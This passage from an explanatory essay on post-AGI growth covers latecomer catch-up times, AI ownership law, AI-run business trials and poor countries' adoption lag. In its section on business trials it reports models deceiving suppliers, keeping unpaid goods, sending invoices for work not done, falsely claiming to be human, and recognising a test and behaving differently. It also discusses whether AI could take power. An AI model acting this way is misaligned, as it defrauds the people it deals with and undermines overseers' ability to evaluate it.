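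Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI research could make up for diminishing returns as long as a is above about 0.68. The Foundation replies that research is getting harder, since American research productivity has halved about every 13 years. Binder's calculation includes no new technology, so it doesn't depend on who is right. New technology could make growth faster than Binder calculates, but the calculation also assumes full automation, which is optimistic.

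Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026), commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about one in two, but warned against placing much confidence in that number.

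### Closing times

The closing-time formula converts these growth rates into the number of years needed to close the gap. The incumbent again starts with the world's $359 trillion of produced capital and grows at 3% a year.

| Latecomer's growth a year | Starting with $3.6 trillion | Starting with $36 billion | Starting with $359 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 (central case) | 6 years | 12 years | 18 years |
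| 0.65 (with construction delays) | 7 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| 0.42 (half of output consumed) | 12 years | 24 years | 36 years |
| 0.20 (everything takes seven years) | 27 years | 54 years | 81 years |

A single company could reach the amount in the middle column. SpaceX's AI division would spend $36 billion on capital in about nine months at its pace in the first half of 2026.

In Binder's model, a latecomer that starts with the wrong kinds of capital needs roughly two to three more years to get the proportions right. A small latecomer could avoid some of this delay by buying the machines it wanted, but a large one would soon want more machine tools than the world makes.

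The von Neumann rate describes an economy that has every industry, from mines to chip plants. A starting stock of $359 million pays for about one factory, and even $36 billion would cover only a few of the most expensive plants. Until the latecomer owned all the industries it needed, it could grow at these rates only if others sold it the missing parts and bought what it made.

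## Access to existing capital, and an incumbent that uses AI too

An automated industry with no mines or chip plants of its own needs the consent of the people who own them. An AI system acting on its own behalf would need consent for nearly everything, and Grace argues that even a very capable one would gain little power without that consent.

### What intelligence buys one individual

To explain where human power comes from, Grace first compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may work all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he lives in a society that has pooled discoveries for thousands of years and has banks and the internet to help people work together, not because he is cleverer than Alice.

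Within one society, extra intelligence therefore gets a person a larger share of the goods available but doesn't make those goods better. Someone twice as clever as everybody else doesn't get a phone that is twice as good. Grace cites very rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She adds that the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

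A person's share also depends on whether they have a job, citizenship or a high office. An AI would need similar rights and positions, and people could refuse to grant them. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work, as households do, instead of building a separate stock of knowledge. But AI systems probably wouldn't need wages to motivate them, and people would probably own them, so the money from their work would go to the owners.

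Grace concedes that AI systems might compete with people even more strongly than their individual intelligence suggests, because her best guess is that they would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with one another. She also thinks they might take power in the long run, so her argument is mainly a reason to expect a slower rise.

Her figures on earnings are better evidence about people than about AI, because even a very able person can hold only one or two jobs at a time, while an AI can do as many jobs as there are computers to run it.

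### Many workers instead of one

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on this difference in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AI systems that are no better than people at work done on a computer. Training such a system would cost far more than running it. Using one published estimate of both costs, he calculates that the computers that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions.

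Suppose that 300 million AI workers each earned $30,000 a year after paying for their computing, or $9 trillion in total. If they could keep the money and buy capital with it, the world's produced capital would be only about 40 times theirs after one year. If their owners kept the money, the AI workers would still have nothing after ten years. The $30,000 is a generous assumption, because so many new workers would drive down the pay for whatever work they did.

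Grace agrees that the number of copies matters. She writes that AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Many copies can make up for each one's small share, but only if they have some claim on what they earn.

### Giving an AI a business to run

Several companies have tested whether today's AI can turn a small sum into a larger one. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model could search the web and email Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to ask its staff to restock the shop. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling the model.

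The model lost money as a shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that a second phase, with newer models and better tools, made a profit, although people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and it still ran into legal trouble.

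Customers did more damage when an AI ran a vending machine in a newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that the AI, which had $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results from September:

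| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

At GPT-6 Astra's growth rate, the closing-time formula gives about four years to close a millionfold lead. But one vending machine has a limited number of customers, and the model can't use its profits to open a second. It made about $41 a day, and would have made little more if it had started with $5,000. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000, which is still well above the model's result.

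The scores may also misjudge what the models could do elsewhere. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, which a real supplier would probably stop tolerating. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised that it was being tested and suspected its customers and suppliers of being part of the test. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

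Tests with real money have gone worse. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and running them cost another $2,800. One model sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Most of the others were idle for much of the time.

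In the newest test, which began on 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude Fable 5.2, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, compared with $203 for Claude, although it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists Claude's businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503.

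Many human businesses would also lose money in their first three days, so this is weak evidence about what the models could earn in a year. Longer trials have had mixed results. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), Andon Labs found that the best models could run real vending machines at a profit by late 2025. It then gave AI agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were losing money in September 2026, partly because they had to pay rent and human staff.

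The office vending machines had nearby customers and people to restock them, while the new online businesses started with no customers. Teece's point that innovators need complementary assets, such as distribution, to profit from their inventions applies to AI entrepreneurs as much as to chipmakers.

### What the law lets an AI own

In all these tests, people or companies supplied whatever required a legal person. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café before it put an agent called Mona in charge. Anthropic's shopkeeper legally owned nothing, although its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, began "You are the owner of a vending machine".

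American and European law treats an AI system as something that people own or use, so an AI can't hold title to a building, own shares or be a party to a contract. In nearly every American state, software can still make a contract without a person checking it, but the contract binds the person or company using the software. An AI can't own an invention either, and courts in the United States and Britain have refused even to let one be named as the inventor on a patent.

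The money an AI earns therefore belongs to whoever owns the business it works for. Some legal scholars have suggested that a person could get around this by setting up an American limited liability company whose rules oblige it to follow an AI's decisions, and then withdrawing, leaving it with no human members. This probably would not work, because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

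An AI could control capital without owning it, however. It could decide for years how a company spends its money while the shareholders still legally owned the company. An AI with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the contents, whoever legally owns them.

These rules do little to slow an automated company with human owners, because the company can sign leases and borrow like any other. They matter much more for an AI acting for itself, which would have to find a person willing to hold its property and trust that person not to keep it.

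### Whether old wealth keeps its power

If only people can own capital, today's owners might keep their lead indefinitely. At present, it is surprisingly hard to turn money into results, because the most talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money, but SpaceX overtook it. If AI could do all work, an owner could run as many copies of the best AI engineer as the available computers allowed. Existing capital would become more powerful, and a gifted newcomer without money could offer owners little that they couldn't get from AI.

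Europe's landowners, by contrast, lost most of their relative power in the two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began, in many countries without a political revolution. At the start they owned most of the capital and dominated politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. But factories and railways earned more than farmland, and landowners knew little about running them. Founders who started with a small loan could reinvest their profits and keep control, so outsiders had no easy way to buy a stake in every promising new firm.

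Something similar could happen after AI if the most valuable new capital is a kind that today's owners don't have. Even if investors bought into it, the managers, or the AI systems advising them, might make all the important decisions.

How fast old owners lose ground depends on how much of the growth goes to others. Suppose that they own everything at the start, and that each time the economy doubles, their wealth grows by somewhat less than 100%:

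| Growth in old owners' wealth per doubling of the economy | Their share after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 50% | 6% |

Over ten doublings of the economy, a small leak hardly affects the old owners, but a large one makes them nearly irrelevant. Ten doublings would take a decade if the economy doubled every year.

The comparison with landowners has a serious weakness when the newcomers are AI systems. Industrialists could own factories, take out loans and go to court, but AI systems can't under present law, so whatever today's owners lose would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Some landowners also profited from industry, because they had coal under their fields or land near a growing city. The owners of power stations, ports and mines might profit from AI in a similar way.

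### An incumbent that speeds up

The closing times so far are based on the incumbent's capital growing at 3% a year, which is reasonable only if the incumbent makes little use of AI. Grace points out that an AI acting on its own should be compared with people who have AI tools. For example, an AI artist would work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with an image generator in late 2022.

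The table uses Binder's central growth rate of 0.79 a year for the latecomer and lets the incumbent grow faster:

| Incumbent's growth a year | Years to close a lead of 100 | Years to close a lead of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 12 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 73 |
| 0.70 | 51 | 154 |
| 0.79 | never | never |

An incumbent that adopts the same methods a little less well can stay ahead for decades. But it would take time to reach the growth those methods allow, because it would start with the wrong mix of capital, so a latecomer with the right machines could gain most in the early years.

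### When a lead grows by itself

Growth might also keep accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country could then pull away from the others without attacking them. Once output can buy more AI workers and robots as well as more machines, a larger economy may grow at a faster rate, not just by a larger amount. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

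Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the starting output, t is the time in years and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so it rises as the economy gets bigger. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
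| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

The ratio would stay at 2 with ordinary growth at equal rates, and it would shrink in the standard growth model. Here, the larger country benefits from its size. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so the formula can apply only before some physical limit slows growth.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely benefit from each other's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United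 States to about 70%.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading with other countries, it would have to work out how to make ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output in every country to a third of its previous level. A leader that expected to double its output every few months might accept that loss, or it could reduce trade gradually to avoid it.

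The objection Forethought finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy the leader by distilling its AI models and taking apart its robots. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach a German factory to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

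The winners also face a risk. If 51 people out of 100 join forces to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join, although a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the group together.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such efforts have had mixed results. Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but AI developers have often copied one another's abilities within months.

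A single company would find this harder. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If it had nine months before rivals caught up with its AI, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. With yearly doubling it would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Forethought originally judged this unlikely, but later added that it looks more plausible if the company's AI first improves its own software very quickly.

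### Poor countries and the adoption lag

A gap can also widen when size gives no advantage and everyone eventually gets the same technology. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models economies in which machines take over more tasks as they get cheaper. Growth in the rich countries rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. Poor countries get the same boost ten years later.

A fixed lag in years produces a larger income gap when the leading economy grows faster. An economy ten years behind a leader that grows at 2% a year has an income about 18% lower than the leader's. If the leader grows at 18% a year, the same lag leaves the follower with a sixth of the leader's income.

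Latham-Proença isolates this effect by comparing a poor country that adopts AI late with the same country adopting it at once. The gap between the two reaches

e^(B × D)

where B is the full boost to yearly growth and D is the lag in years. With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, that is e^1.6, or almost 5. The gap widens until year 25, when the late adopter has received the whole boost. After that it stays the same, because nothing in the model closes it.

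The result depends heavily on both numbers. The model also gives growth rates for cases in which machines take over only some of the tasks that people do now:

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Final growth a year | Income gap, 5-year lag | Income gap, 10-year lag | Income gap, 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Three quarters | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
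| All | 18% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

If growth instead rose to Binder's central rate, a lag of only one year would more than double the gap.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a less technical post on the same model, explains why poor countries would adopt late. Low wages are one reason. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Malawi who earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans, have less reliable electricity and do more physical work, which AI will probably automate later than office work.

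Latham-Proença based the ten-year lag partly on history. Poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after rich ones, faster than they got older technologies. But the difference in how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives has been growing. The lag also fits the model, in which automation starts to pay about ten years later in a poor country if the price of machines halves every three years and machines cost ten times as much there relative to labour.

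The 18% growth rate has less support. It comes from another theoretical model, in which people invest more than half of their income. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 5% a year in 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. The effects would also differ if robots remained poor at physical work, because countries with many young workers could specialise in it. Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries, so a large estimated benefit from faster adoption also helps justify his own work.

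The post describes several possible outcomes after year 25. The gap could stay at about fivefold, or AI's boost to growth could fade in rich countries while poor countries are still receiving theirs, letting them catch up again. Growth might also keep accelerating and widen the gap enormously. In the most hopeful case, poor countries grow faster than rich ones because useful ideas are free to copy. Latham-Proença doubts that this would happen automatically, since many of the gains would come from expensive machines that somebody has to buy.

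The model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that every poor country eventually automates as much as the rich ones. Many countries never fully industrialized after the Industrial Revolution. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Countries that did catch up, such as South Korea, earned much of their early foreign income by exporting goods made by low-paid workers. If robots in rich countries could make those goods more cheaply, today's poor countries would have to find another way to pay for their first machines.
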